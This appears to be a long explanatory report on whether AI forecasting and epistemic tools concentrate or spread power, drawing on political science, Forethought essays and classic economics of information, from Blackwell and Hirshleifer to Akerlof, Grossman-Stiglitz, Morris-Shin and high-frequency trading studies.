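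Even a well-informed system's conclusions have to reach the ruler. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a model in which repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, so he chooses advisers for loyalty rather than competence and makes worse decisions. AI could reduce this problem by giving him a competent adviser that wouldn't try to replace him. But officials would still choose what data it received, and they could leave out facts that might hurt their careers.

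The reply from Farrell and his co-authors is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will make dictators all-knowing, but it offers little reassurance. They warn in their essay's subtitle that AI "makes dictators more dangerous", and a ruler who is wrong about his neighbours may start a war. A regime can also survive without good information if it is violent enough. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that Iran's cameras failed to stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026, and that the government survived by shooting protesters.

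### Companies that know more than everyone else

The argument about suppliers starts from the public's ignorance about the companies whose tools it uses. The social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff is known for her account of surveillance capitalism, in which companies treat people's private lives as free raw material for predicting what they will do. In *Caveat Usor*, she calls the result epistemic inequality, a growing gap between what people can know and what others can know about them. She warns, "Unequal knowledge about us produces unequal power over us."

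Zuboff's example is Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer whose old foreclosure kept appearing when people searched for his name on Google. In 2014 the European Court of Justice gave him a right to have the links removed. Zuboff thinks the real issue was who should control knowledge of his past, and that the court took some of that control from Google and gave it back to him. Many others saw a conflict between his privacy and the public's right to know. Zuboff asks three questions about any such arrangement: who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides.

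Even with better forecasting tools, the public couldn't answer those questions. A borrower can use an $8 forecast to learn whether interest rates will rise, but not what a lender has inferred about her from ten years of searches.

Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, applies similar reasoning to AI companies. *Epistemic rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (Hantula, Vahti and colleagues, 2026) argues that the concentration of power over knowledge in the largest technology firms is as serious as the concentration of economic power. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. When smaller AI developers ran short of computing power, these firms supplied it in return for access to many of the developers' inventions. The large firms then learn what people want from AI through their search engines, shops and office software, which helps them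 improve their next products.

The companies also have more say over the rules. Hantula and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest technology firms increased their spending on lobbying in the European Union by 16.5% between 2021 and 2023, to €113 million. Lobbyists often offer officials detailed drafts of legal text. An official who understands AI less well than the lobbyist may struggle to tell a helpful draft from a self-serving one, so companies can use their greater knowledge to shape the law in their favor.

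The memorandum is convincing about the companies' resources but says less about how they have used them to influence the public's beliefs. It describes political manipulation through chatbots as plausible but doesn't claim that it has happened on a large scale. It also accepts that the shortage of computing power has eased. Much of the memorandum is about who decides how companies develop AI, and it proposes four rights for citizens: to information about AI, to the skills to understand it, to a say in decisions, and to form opinions without manipulation.

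A supplier can affect what people are able to do without changing what they believe. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) points out that restrictions on AI models govern help with a task, not publication, so they can reach organising, drafting and translating, which social media moderators never controlled. Suppose one of the 100 officials asks an AI model to draft a pledge to refuse the president's order. If the model declines, the pledge may never be written, and there will be no deleted post for anyone to complain about.

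### Cheap tools and polluted information

Optimists reply that AI tools spread too quickly for anyone to keep them to themselves. The economist Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that the café example also works in reverse. If AI can give headquarters the manager's knowledge, it can also give her what headquarters knows about marketing and supply chains, for instance, and she might no longer need the chain. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it on an innovation task.

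Goldfarb adds that computers, the internet and mobile phones all became cheap and common, and that 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. He sees no specific reason for better AI to spread less widely, as long as several companies compete and governments allow open models, which anyone can download and run.

This argument is strong for absolute gains but weaker for relative ones, because two people can both use AI while one has a much better system and much better data. In the model of the two firms, the small firm soon gets the large firm's old tool through diffusion. Whether that is soon enough depends on the kind of competition. A café owner can manage well with last year's forecasting tool, but a trader with last year's tool may lose money to someone with this year's.

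The other reply is that powerful people also rely on the information they pollute. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* imagines companies and governments that use AI to distract the public and outmanoeuvre their critics. In this scenario, their own AI systems learn from the same corrupted material, and eventually even the people who think they control the story can't see clearly what is happening. A footnote raises the opposite possibility, that elites keep excellent information for themselves and deliberately leave everyone else confused. Forethought doesn't know which is more likely.

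Whether better AI tools for finding the truth concentrate power probably depends on the kind of power. An investment firm finds out every day whether its forecasts were right, and it loses money until it fixes the bad ones. A ruler whose officials are afraid of him may not find out that he is wrong until people revolt.

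## The views that it depends on the tool, or that little will change

A browser button that traces a claim to its source will probably affect power differently from a program for rehearsing a party takeover, even if both run on the same AI model. Forethought therefore thinks the outcome depends on which tools people build first and who gets them, while optimists and pessimists both tend to treat epistemic tools as a single kind of thing. Other writers doubt that any of the tools will change much, because people already have good advice and ignore it.

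### Floor and ceiling

A society could get better at finding the truth by improving everyone's understanding, or by improving the judgement of the people who already think most clearly. Forethought leaves open which of these a good future requires.

AI tools that can leave people better informed may narrow or widen the gap between those people. A free button that flags misleading citations narrows it, because the button mostly helps readers who would otherwise have believed them. A planning tool that takes a trained analyst a week to use mostly helps organisations that already employ trained analysts, so it widens the gap.

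The argument for the ceiling is that a few organisations will soon make unusually important decisions. Forethought's 2024 essay focuses on the leading AI companies and governments when AI first becomes able to transform society. Its author wants them to see early how much AI could improve their reasoning, so that they start investing in it. If one of them is about to make a disastrous mistake, informing its leaders is faster than informing the electorate. But these are also the organisations that pessimists least want to strengthen, and the author expects them to have a head start anyway because they have the newest models.

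Helping the clearest thinkers think even better is less likely to concentrate power if they aren't also the most powerful people. An auditor or a university epidemiologist could use a first-rate tool to catch a ministry's mistakes, which would improve the best thinking available without giving the ministry any new advantage.

### Tools that gain or lose value as they spread

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, promotes a version of this in *d/acc* (2025), short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

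Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* applies the idea to AI tools that help groups reach agreements. These tools could help citizens organise against a corrupt governor, but could also help companies fix prices or officers plan a coup. Forethought therefore wants people to speed up carefully chosen tools rather than the whole class.

Provenance tracing is one of the more promising tools. It would trace claims back to their sources and flag groups of sources that cite only each other. Forethought expects politicians to respond with subtler language, but it still expects a clear benefit because provenance is hard to fake.

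The tool's value should grow as more people use it. Suppose a minister gains one point of support from each reader who believes a lie and loses three from each reader who catches it. If 10 of her 100 readers use the tool, she gains 90 points and loses 30, so she lies. If 30 use it, she would gain 70 and lose 90, so she tells the truth, which also benefits the 70 readers who don't use the tool.

Private scenario planning works the other way round, losing value as more rivals use it. Suppose a faction's planner finds a weakness in its party's rules that would let the faction take over the leadership, and the plan is worth 100 points if nobody blocks it. Each rival faction with a similar planner has a 30% chance of spotting the weakness and closing it. The plan is then worth 70 points on average with one such rival, 17 with five, and 3 with ten. In practice the value might fall more slowly,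 because rivals using the same product may all miss the weakness.

This gives companies a reason to build the planner before provenance tracing, which is the wrong order. The planner is worth most to its first customer, who will pay well for it, while the first user of provenance tracing gets little. Forethought admits that a tool useful only at scale is hard to start building, because it has few early users to show what works. It suggests starting with parts that are useful on their own. *A Full Epistemic Stack* gives the example of attaching records of origin and authorship to material now, so that later tools can trace claims and check track records more easily.

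Some tools could be used for either defence or attack. What Forethought calls charter tech would read an organisation's rules, predict how people might abuse them and propose safer versions. A party could use it to repair its constitution, or a faction could use it to find weaknesses to exploit. Forethought thinks charter tech could do harm if few people have it but could be very beneficial if access is wide. Whether it is defensive therefore depends on who has it as well as on the software.

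### Checking a plan and making one

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) is about which of AI's large effects will come first. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that a government with authoritarian leanings might get much better strategic advice from an AI tool before anyone else did. It could use the advice to make its power permanent, and the public might never learn that the tool existed. Lizka Vaintrob, who co-wrote the article, agreed that access to the tools and their adoption matter, as well as their design.

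A commenter in the same thread asked whether a tool can counter its own misuse. If it can, reasonably wide access might be enough protection. One reason for hope is that checking whether a proposal concentrates power often takes less work than inventing one that does. The faction might have to search through thousands of possible rule changes to find a good one, while its opponents need to examine only the one it puts forward.

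Opponents can't check a faction's proposal if the faction never has to publish it, and even when they can see it, they have to know what to look for. Suppose the faction spreads its plan over three amendments, which lower the quorum, move the annual meeting to August and let the executive fill vacancies. Each looks harmless alone. If members propose 30 amendments that year, an opponent who suspects a combination has 4,060 sets of three to consider. That search favours whoever has more computing power.

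The reply also covers groups that use AI to collude against outsiders. Outsiders then have a strong reason to stop them, provided they can foresee the collusion and act together. But the loss to each outsider may be too small to prompt action. If three building firms overcharge a city of a million people by $10 million, each resident loses $10, so hardly anyone will spend $8 on a forecast and then an evening at a council meeting. The reply ends with the comment "It's confusing".

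### What the first view rules out

People who think the effect depends on the tool can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Whether power spreads or concentrates, they can attribute it to which tools came first. Their view is informative only if they say in advance which tools would spread power and which would concentrate it, and accept that certain results would count against them.

The comparison above does make their view testable. If most readers used provenance tracing and politicians still lied just as often, including to people who don't use it, the optimistic half of the view would be wrong. If the first users of scenario planners kept their lead for years after their rivals had equally good ones, wide access would have come too late to help, and the pessimists would be closer to the truth. Two similar countries that adopt the same tools in opposite orders should also end up with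 noticeably different outcomes, because otherwise there is little to gain from steering the order of adoption.

Forethought has made few predictions of this kind. It says it isn't yet confident which coordination tools are best to build, and hasn't seen a convincing analysis by anyone else. For now the view is more useful for choosing projects than for predicting effects on power.

Steering may also be harder than the view assumes, because most of these tools run on general AI models, and improving a model's ability to trace evidence may improve its ability to plan as well. A defensive tool's head start might be short too. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ordinary chatbots are only 9 to 12 months behind the specialised forecasting systems, and expects the big AI companies to copy what the specialists do.

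### Will people use better answers?

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that forecasts can get much better, but the tools could also change little because people don't consult them or act on their answers. In July 2026 Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that every day he sees clever, technically skilled people post false opinions that they could correct by briefly consulting an AI, including some people who are building or investing in that AI. He adds that governments already follow policies that no honest expert supports, and asks why one more expert opposing them should make a difference.

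These are one blogger's impressions, and they are biased because people who ask an AI, learn that they are wrong and say nothing don't appear on anyone's feed. But Alexander also offers himself as an example. He asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. His own movement had just put its money and energy into getting such a treaty, and he remained hopeful.

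He had reasons. The forecasters have proved themselves mostly on short-term questions with clear answers, and AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters on the future of AI. A treaty could also be worth working for even at a 2% chance, if enough depends on it. But almost anyone can find reasons like these for ignoring a forecast they dislike.

Oliver Sourbut, another author of the article on transformative AI, was the reader who told Forethought that motivation may be the larger problem. He treats good understanding as roughly how much people try to find the truth multiplied by how well they can do it. Suppose a voter checks 5 of every 100 political claims she hears and judges 60% of those correctly, so she gets 3 right. A perfect tool would raise that to 5. Checking 20 claims with her old methods would raise it to 12.

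However, Sourbut also says that ability and motivation affect each other. Flooding a debate with fakes can work even if nobody believes them, as long as readers realize they can't tell what is true and give up. A tool that made checking easy again would give those readers a reason to try, so better ability could restore some of the missing motivation.

An AI argument tool won't help people find the truth if they would rather keep their beliefs. A tool that can find the best objection to a belief can probably also find the best excuse for keeping it, and the user decides which to ask for. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a piece of speculative fiction, raises the possibility that AI will help people hold on to false beliefs indefinitely.

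### Where AI gets little feedback

The computer engineer Wei Dai has a different complaint, that AI may help least with some of the questions that matter most. Developers train AI with huge amounts of data or with feedback that is quick and easy to get. A computer can check a proof or run a program within seconds. Nobody can score a philosophical argument or a 30-year strategy that way, so Dai expects AI to lag in both.

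Dai describes the difficulty as a tree of arguments. If every argument has three replies and each reply has three more, the tenth round contains 59,049 replies. AI can write them all, but somebody has to judge which branches are worth following, and philosophers who have read the same literature still disagree about that. He thinks AI could slow these fields down if it gets better at making bad ideas persuasive than at finding good ones.

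Dai isn't certain about the lag, and has also suggested that philosophy and strategy might advance faster than science because they don't have to wait for experiments. He would still want good strategic advice from AI, though he doubts that the people in charge would think to ask for it or would trust it.

If he is right about feedback, progress will be uneven, which isn't the same as little change. Predictions about next quarter's sales or next month's vote can soon be checked, so AI can learn to make them. Investors, managers and campaign staff care most about these predictions. A citizen who wants to know what her country should aim for over the next generation would get much less help.

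### When being right pays

A selfish voter has almost no financial reason to buy a good forecast. If her vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would be worth $10,000 to her, voting correctly is worth a tenth of a cent on average. A fund with $100 million to invest gains $100,000 if a forecast raises its expected return by 0.1 percentage points. If the forecast costs $8, the fund should buy it and the voter shouldn't.

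Alexander expects uptake to follow this pattern. He thinks AI will transform finance first. He expects businesses to ask it how much a new product would earn, partly because their investors will be asking too, and political consultants to ask which advertisement would win the most votes. If these predictions are right, a consultant could test 50 slogans on an AI while hardly any voters ask one whether the winning slogan is true. The claim that the public won't listen would then support the pessimists, because the consultant would learn more and the public would not.

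Firms don't always want to know the truth. Forethought points out that an organisation adopts a new tool only if somebody inside is willing to risk their reputation on it. A manager whose favourite project might be given a 7% chance of success has a good reason not to ask for a forecast. A trader can't avoid the truth for long, because she sees her losses the same day. Uptake should therefore be fastest where results come quickly and the people making decisions bear the consequences of their mistakes.

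The public might still benefit without looking for the tools. Forethought suggests building them into social networks and browsers, or selling protection against manipulation the way companies sell antivirus software. As with track records, readers could share the cost. Forethought estimates that checking everything one person reads in an hour would cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars, but that an AI-written note on a single post costs one to ten cents, and thousands of people might see it. Commercial demand could still direct the tools toward other users. Forethought proposes finance firms, which would trade on the results, as one of the first customers for tracking whether companies tell the truth.

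Alexander sees some reasons the public might come to trust AI forecasts more than human ones. An exact figure such as 11% sounds natural from a machine, and a well-known product is easier to cite than an unknown expert. He thinks several bad calls by experts in the late 2010s and early 2020s damaged trust in expertise, and that a run of good calls by AI might slowly rebuild it. But he expects that to take many years, while a trading firm can start using a better forecast as soon as it sees a profit in doing so.

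## When information benefits everyone and when it only moves money

A farmer who uses a better forecast to bring in her harvest before a storm leaves society with more food, while a trading firm that profits from one may gain only what somebody else loses. Economists explained most of this difference from the 1950s to the 1980s, and their models help show which AI tools should make a society richer and which should mainly redistribute its wealth.

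### One farmer and a storm

Suppose a farmer can harvest today and earn $60,000, or wait a week for the crop to ripen. The ripe crop would be worth $100,000, but there is a 50% chance that a storm will destroy it first. Waiting would earn her $50,000 on average, so she harvests today.

Now she gets a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether or not a storm is coming. If it predicts a storm, she harvests. If it predicts calm, she waits and makes $80,000 on average. She hears each prediction half the time, so she now averages $70,000. A perfect forecast would raise that to $80,000.

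A forecast that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing to her. Even when it predicts calm, waiting brings $60,000 on average, the same amount she could get today without the risk. But it doesn't harm her, because she can ignore it.

The statistician David Blackwell made this idea exact in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). Under the definition he uses, one source of information is more informative than another if every decision-maker can do at least as well with it, whatever she is deciding and whatever she wants. The 80% forecast is more informative than the 60% one because the farmer could turn it into a 60% forecast by rolling a die and reversing the prediction whenever she got a one or a two, but she couldn't use dice to turn a 60% forecast into an 80% one.

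Blackwell showed that if a rival source is a noisier copy of yours in this sense, yours is more informative. He also proved the converse for questions with two possible answers, such as storm or calm, and gave a general proof in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains the intuition that someone with extra information can always ignore it.

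This is a stricter standard than a good average Brier score. A tool that predicts frost very well and storms poorly might have a better average score than another tool and still be worse for this farmer.

Blackwell's theorem is about one person facing nature, such as a farmer reading a storm forecast. The storm doesn't react to what she knows, but buyers, rivals and insurers change what they offer when they learn something or suspect that she has. All the harm in the rest of this section comes from those reactions.

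### A tip about tomorrow's price

Suppose a merchant learns on Monday that an official crop report on Tuesday will raise the price of wheat from $200 to $220 a tonne. He buys 1,000 tonnes from farmers on Monday and makes $20,000, which the farmers would have made if they had waited a day. Like the developer's forecast about the railway station, the tip adds nothing to total wealth, so whatever it cost to produce is a loss overall.

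In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is early news of something that everyone will eventually find out. Discovery means finding something that would stay unknown if nobody looked for it, such as a new alloy.

Hirshleifer's main example is a community in which everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if conditions are good or 80 if they are bad. The chance of a good year is 60%. People can't store corn or grow more of it, but they can trade promises to deliver corn in a good year or in a bad one. If one person secretly learns that the year will be good, he sells his promises of bad-year corn, which he knows are worthless, and buys 133 more units of good-year corn. With the preferences Hirshleifer assumes, the chance to learn the outcome early is worth as much to him as having 40%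 more corn in both years. If he can also resell his promises once the news gets out, it is worth almost as much as having twice the corn.

Hirshleifer then asks how much the whole community should pay an outsider to tell everybody the same thing, and answers "None at all!" The price of good-year corn would rise and the price of bad-year corn would fall to zero, but everyone would eat what they would have eaten anyway.

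Information can benefit the whole community once people can produce something. In Hirshleifer's next example, each person can give up one unit of corn now to grow 2.5 more units next year, but they have to choose in advance whether to prepare for a good year or a bad one. Corn for a bad year has a higher price because it would be scarce, so they all prepare for a bad year. If everyone learns beforehand that the year will be good, they all prepare for a good year instead, and the community has more to eat.

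But if only one person knows that the year will be good, he still prepares for a bad one. He can sell the promise of bad-year corn, which he knows is worthless, at the old price and use the money to buy about 4.2 units of good-year corn. Preparing for the good year would give him only 2.5. So private knowledge can make someone rich without improving even his own production decisions.

In Hirshleifer's account, the informed person does have one reason to share his news. After buying good-year corn, he wants the news to spread so that the corn's price goes up. A trader with a good AI forecast has the same motive, so the public may learn something useful soon after he buys. That helps only if someone still has time to act on it. News about next summer's wheat, for example, is worth more to society before sowing than on the day before an official report.

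People can also spend far too much on finding things out. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run, but knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is sure of his horse expects to win $90 in bets, which isn't enough to pay for the race. But if several owners are each sure of their own horse, they will share the cost. Investment firms that each believe they have the best forecasting model could overspend in the same way on a much larger scale.

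Real inventions usually benefit society and also move money between people. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, patented in 1794, made cotton much cheaper to process, and it also changed the prices of cotton land, warehouses and shipping businesses. Whitney spent years in court trying to collect on the patent, but he might have made a fortune by buying land, because he knew about the gin before anyone else. Hirshleifer finds no necessary link between the sizes of these two effects. He notes that a small improvement in locomotives might send a new railway along a different route and make some landowners rich at the expense of others.

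### News that arrives before the insurance

Accurate news can make everybody worse off, even when they all hear it at the same time. Suppose one of two people will have $150 next year and the other will have $50, and each is equally likely to get the larger amount. If they agree now to split the total equally, each is sure of $100.

If they learn who will be lucky before they make the agreement, the lucky one won't sign. Each then faces an even chance of $150 or $50, which averages $100 but is risky. To measure the cost of the risk, economists use a utility function, which says how much good each extra dollar does. If utility is the square root of money, then

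- sharing gives √100 = 10
- learning first gives ½√150 + ½√50 ≈ 9.66, the same as a certain $93.30.

Before the news came out, each of them would have paid up to about $6.70 to stop it. Hirshleifer likewise concluded that a whole community of people who dislike risk would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading.

The news does no damage if the two sign the insurance contract before they learn it. News that comes earlier can still be worth having, despite the damage, if it helps them prevent the loss. Suppose a flood destroys $100 worth of the unlucky one's property and leaves her with $50. If a warning lets her save just over $10 worth of that property, both are better off with the warning and no insurance than with insurance and no warning.

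An AI system that predicts illness could produce either kind of information. A prediction that leads to early treatment is like the flood warning, but one that no doctor can act on may only prevent the patient from buying insurance.

### When only one side knows

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows that knowledge on one side of a deal can destroy a market that would have worked if both sides had been ignorant. In his example, converted to dollars, owners value their used cars at anywhere from nothing to $2,000, with every value equally common. Buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does, so every car ought to be sold. But only the owners know which cars are good.

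At a price of $1,000, owners offer only cars worth less than $1,000 to them. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and so $750 to a buyer, who refuses to pay $1,000. If the price falls to $600, owners withdraw the better cars, and the rest are worth $450 on average to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth only three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody buys.

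If both sides could see the quality, and buyers had enough money, all the cars would sell and the average sale would create $500 of value. The same would happen if neither side could see it. The average car would then be worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, and they could agree on a price in between. So an AI diagnostic tool could make this market collapse if only owners had it, and giving it to buyers too could restore trade.

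A wider gap in knowledge between buyers and sellers can reduce or increase trade. Levin (2001), in *Information and the Market for Lemons*, found that better-informed sellers make buyers more suspicious but may also be more willing to sell. Giving buyers the sellers' information, however, improves trade as long as people buy less when the price rises. This is a good argument for starting with tools for whoever knows less, such as patients, tenants and small borrowers.

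Akerlof's examples show that the effects of better information depend on who lacks it. In a 1956 American survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, but only 31% of those over 65 did. He argues that older applicants knew more about their health than insurers could find out. When insurers raised prices to cover the risk, healthier applicants dropped out, and those who remained cost even more to insure. A forecasting tool for insurers would solve this problem, but a very accurate one would bring back the problem of the two people with $150 or $50, because insurers would charge sick people the full expected cost of their care. Akerlof thought his argument favoured Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. A scheme that covers everyone, whatever their forecast, avoids both problems.

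Akerlof's account of rural India is closer to the question of power. Big-city banks charged their best customers 6 to 10% interest, while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50%. A middleman who borrowed in the city and lent in the village would attract the people least likely to repay, since he couldn't tell them from the others. The moneylender could, because he had known them for years. Akerlof calls these interest rates the leading cause of landlessness in India. The moneylender's knowledge had social value because it made possible loans that nobody else would have risked, but it also gave him power over his neighbours. A tool that let outside banks judge borrowers as well as he did could preserve those loans while removing much of his power.

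Guarantees, brand names and professional licences are older ways to reassure the side of a deal that knows less. Akerlof warns that such institutions can lead to "concentrations of power" with bad effects of their own. Indian investors who feared fraud preferred companies run by well-known managing agencies, and those agencies came to control about two-thirds of the assets of the country's public companies. An AI tool that everyone trusts to judge quality could gain control over suppliers in the same way.

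### Cheaper for everyone, or cheaper for some

People in a financial market can learn something from the price without doing any research. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), work out how much this limits what informed traders can gain. In their model, some traders pay for research on a risky asset, and the rest only watch its price. When the research is encouraging, the traders who have it buy and push the price up, which reveals part of what they know. The price doesn't reveal all of it, because it also moves for reasons unrelated to the research.

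If research pays better than it costs, more traders buy it. Their trades make the price more revealing, and there are fewer uninformed traders left for each of them to profit from. This continues until a trader does equally well either way, which in their model happens when

V(price) / V(research) = e^(2ac).

V(research) is the uncertainty about the asset's return, measured as a variance, that remains for someone who has the research. V(price) is the same measure for someone who sees only the price. The research costs c, and a measures how much traders dislike risk.

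Suppose that research costs $1,000 and that traders are cautious enough to make ac equal to 0.2. In equilibrium, the price-watchers have 49% more uncertainty than the researchers. If the cost falls to $500 for everyone, more people buy the research and the difference falls to 22%. In both cases the advantage of being informed is worth what the research costs, so the researchers end up no better off than anyone else. If the cost keeps falling, everybody buys the research before it reaches zero. They then all believe the same thing, and speculative trading stops.

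The formula doesn't include the quality of the research. If research improves and its cost stays the same, both groups become better informed and the ratio between them doesn't change, because the market price passes on enough of the improvement. This is encouraging for people who can't afford the best tools, at least if they trade in a market like this. It doesn't help a farmer selling one field, who has no market price to learn from.

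All the traders in the model pay the same price for research. If a few firms could instead get it for $100 while everyone else paid $1,000, the same reasoning implies that each of those firms should make a net gain of $900. The research must still be worth $1,000 to buyers as long as some people pay full price, because otherwise they would stop buying it. The favoured firms' gain shrinks only if there are so many of them that their trades reveal too much for anyone else to find the research worth buying.

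So if forecasts get cheaper for everyone, traders who use them should have less of an advantage in markets, whereas a discount only for insiders, such as an AI company trading on its own model's forecasts, should create one. The model assumes that each trader is too small to move the price, which isn't true of a giant fund, and only trading records can show whether real gains follow this pattern. Grossman and Stiglitz also leave open whether society benefits from more informative prices.

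### A public forecast that everyone leans on

Publishing a forecast might avoid these problems, but people may give it too much weight. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) starts from John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick. In the paper's model, each person wants to act on the truth but also to stay close to what everyone else does. Each person has private evidence, and everyone sees the same public signal. The public signal is evidence about both the truth and what other people will do.

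In equilibrium, the weight each person puts on the public signal is

α / (α + β(1 − r)).

α is the precision of the public signal and β that of the private evidence, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much people care about matching each other. Someone who cared only about the truth would use α / (α + β). The table shows the difference when r is 0.75 and β is 1.

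| Precision of public signal | Best weight for accuracy | Weight people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |

A poor public signal makes people less accurate than no signal at all. Each person has good reason to follow it, because they rightly expect the others to do so. They all make the same mistake and largely ignore the private evidence that would have corrected it. Morris and Shin add that people may stop paying to collect such evidence.

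Many readers took this as a case for secrecy, especially at central banks. In a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, Svensson (2006) showed that the model mostly supports the opposite view. More precise public information does harm only if

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r),

and the right-hand side is never more than one-eighth. The public signal therefore has to be less than one-eighth as precise as a single person's private evidence before a small improvement makes things worse. Central banks spend far more on forecasting than any private firm, and he cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts beat private ones. If the two kinds of information are equally precise, publishing is always better than silence.

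Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in a reply under the same title, but showed that more precise public information can still do harm when public and private sources share an error. In their example, a central bank has two equally noisy sources, one of which shares an error with everybody's private evidence. Using both sources makes the bank's announcement twice as precise as using only the clean one, yet the public's average squared error is 0.39, compared with 0.35 if the bank ignores the contaminated source. Svensson replies that using both sources helps if the shared error is only half as large in the bank's source, which he thinks is a more sensible assumption.

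Shared mistakes seem a bigger danger with AI than they were with central banks. If millions of people form their private opinions by asking the same few models, those opinions can't do much to correct a public forecast from one of those models. Svensson's one-eighth threshold is therefore reassuring about a public AI forecast only if people still have some independent evidence.

The result also depends on what people gain by matching each other. In Morris and Shin's model, one person's gain from guessing what others will do is another's loss, so society gains nothing from it. The 100 officials deciding whether to throw away ballots, however, needed to act together, and a public count was valuable because all of them would rely on it.

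### Production or transfer

The test from this work is whether a tool's answer changes what people produce or only who gets it. Producing here includes preventing losses and making trades that wouldn't otherwise have happened, such as the sale of the good cars in Akerlof's model.

The test applies to each use of a tool, not to the tool itself. If the $8 forecast that gave the plan to halve respiratory infections a 7% chance leads a philanthropist to move money to a more promising vaccine, it may change how many people fall ill. If it leads an investor to buy shares in a cold-remedy maker a day before everyone else does, it mostly moves money from the sellers to him. Defenders of financial markets would answer that more accurate share prices eventually steer money towards better companies. That is a claim about production, and it needs evidence that companies invest differently as a result.

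Users' profits don't show whether a tool benefits everyone. Suppose half the traders in a market get a tool, and each gains $1,000 at the expense of someone in the other half. Comparing the two halves, even in a perfectly randomised trial, would show a difference of $2,000 per person, although the market as a whole has gained nothing.

A better experiment would give the tool to everyone in some markets or villages and to nobody in others, then compare the totals. For farmers, researchers would compare the size of the harvest, minus what the tool cost to run. For a lending tool, they would count the sound loans banks made that they would otherwise have refused. For a health forecast, they would have to count both the people who avoid illness and those who lose their insurance, since a total in dollars would miss the extra risk. Where an experiment is impossible, researchers can usefully ask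 when the fact would have come out anyway and what anyone did differently in the meantime.

The researchers should also record who keeps the gain. A rainfall forecast could double a village's harvest, but the landlord could then raise the rent by the full value of the extra crop.

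## Who gained from better prediction in financial and betting markets

Traders have paid for small improvements in prediction for decades, and exchanges keep detailed records of their trades. Researchers can therefore measure how long a better-informed trader stays ahead and who loses the money she makes.

### Ten millionths of a second

Some of the most expensive races in finance are to act first on news that everybody can see. Suppose a trading firm is offering shares in London at £10.00 when a related price jumps in Chicago, which makes the shares worth £10.01. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while its rivals send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if a rival's order arrives before the cancellation, the rival gains a penny per share at the firm's expense.

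Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the design of the exchange. Even if every firm saw the news at the same moment and had identical computers, one message would still come first, so better equipment for everyone doesn't end the race. Firms have bought microwave links between cities, cables under oceans and space on the roofs of exchanges. In about a decade, these purchases shrank the time differences that decide the race from thousandths of a second to millionths.

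Until recently nobody could measure these races properly, because ordinary market records leave out orders that fail. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) used a legal request to get every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest British companies over nine weeks in 2015. They found an average of 537 races a day for each of the 100 largest companies, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about £2, but races accounted for 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them.

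The firms whose offers are out of date lose first. To cover these losses, they leave a wider gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, so every investor pays a little more. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets, and that ending them would cut the cost of trading by 17%. Someone buying £10,000 of shares would save about 50p. Electronic trading as a whole has made trading much cheaper, so small savers are still better off than before. But firms have a reason to spend up to $5 billion a year on winning the races, while society gains only prices that adjust a few millionths of a second sooner.

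Cramton and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carry them out together at a single price. In the London example, the firm's cancellation would probably arrive in time. If it didn't, the rivals would have to bid against each other, which would push the price towards £10.01. A lead of 10 millionths of a second would matter only if the news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before the auction, about one time in 10,000. Exchanges have a reason to resist, though. They make their money by selling data and speed, not from trading fees, according to a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that hosted a talk by Budish.

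### Counting cars from space

Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to count the cars in his shops' car parks from the air to see how the shops were doing. In 2011 RS Metrics began selling car counts made from satellite pictures. Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, used the company's data on 44 large American retailers and about 67,000 of their shops to find out who profited from the counts.

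Retailers were ranked by how much fuller or emptier their car parks were than a year earlier. In the three days around each retailer's quarterly results, shares in the top 25% did 1.66% better than similar shares, while those in the bottom 25% did 3.10% worse. Buying the first group and betting against the second would have gained an investor 4.76%.

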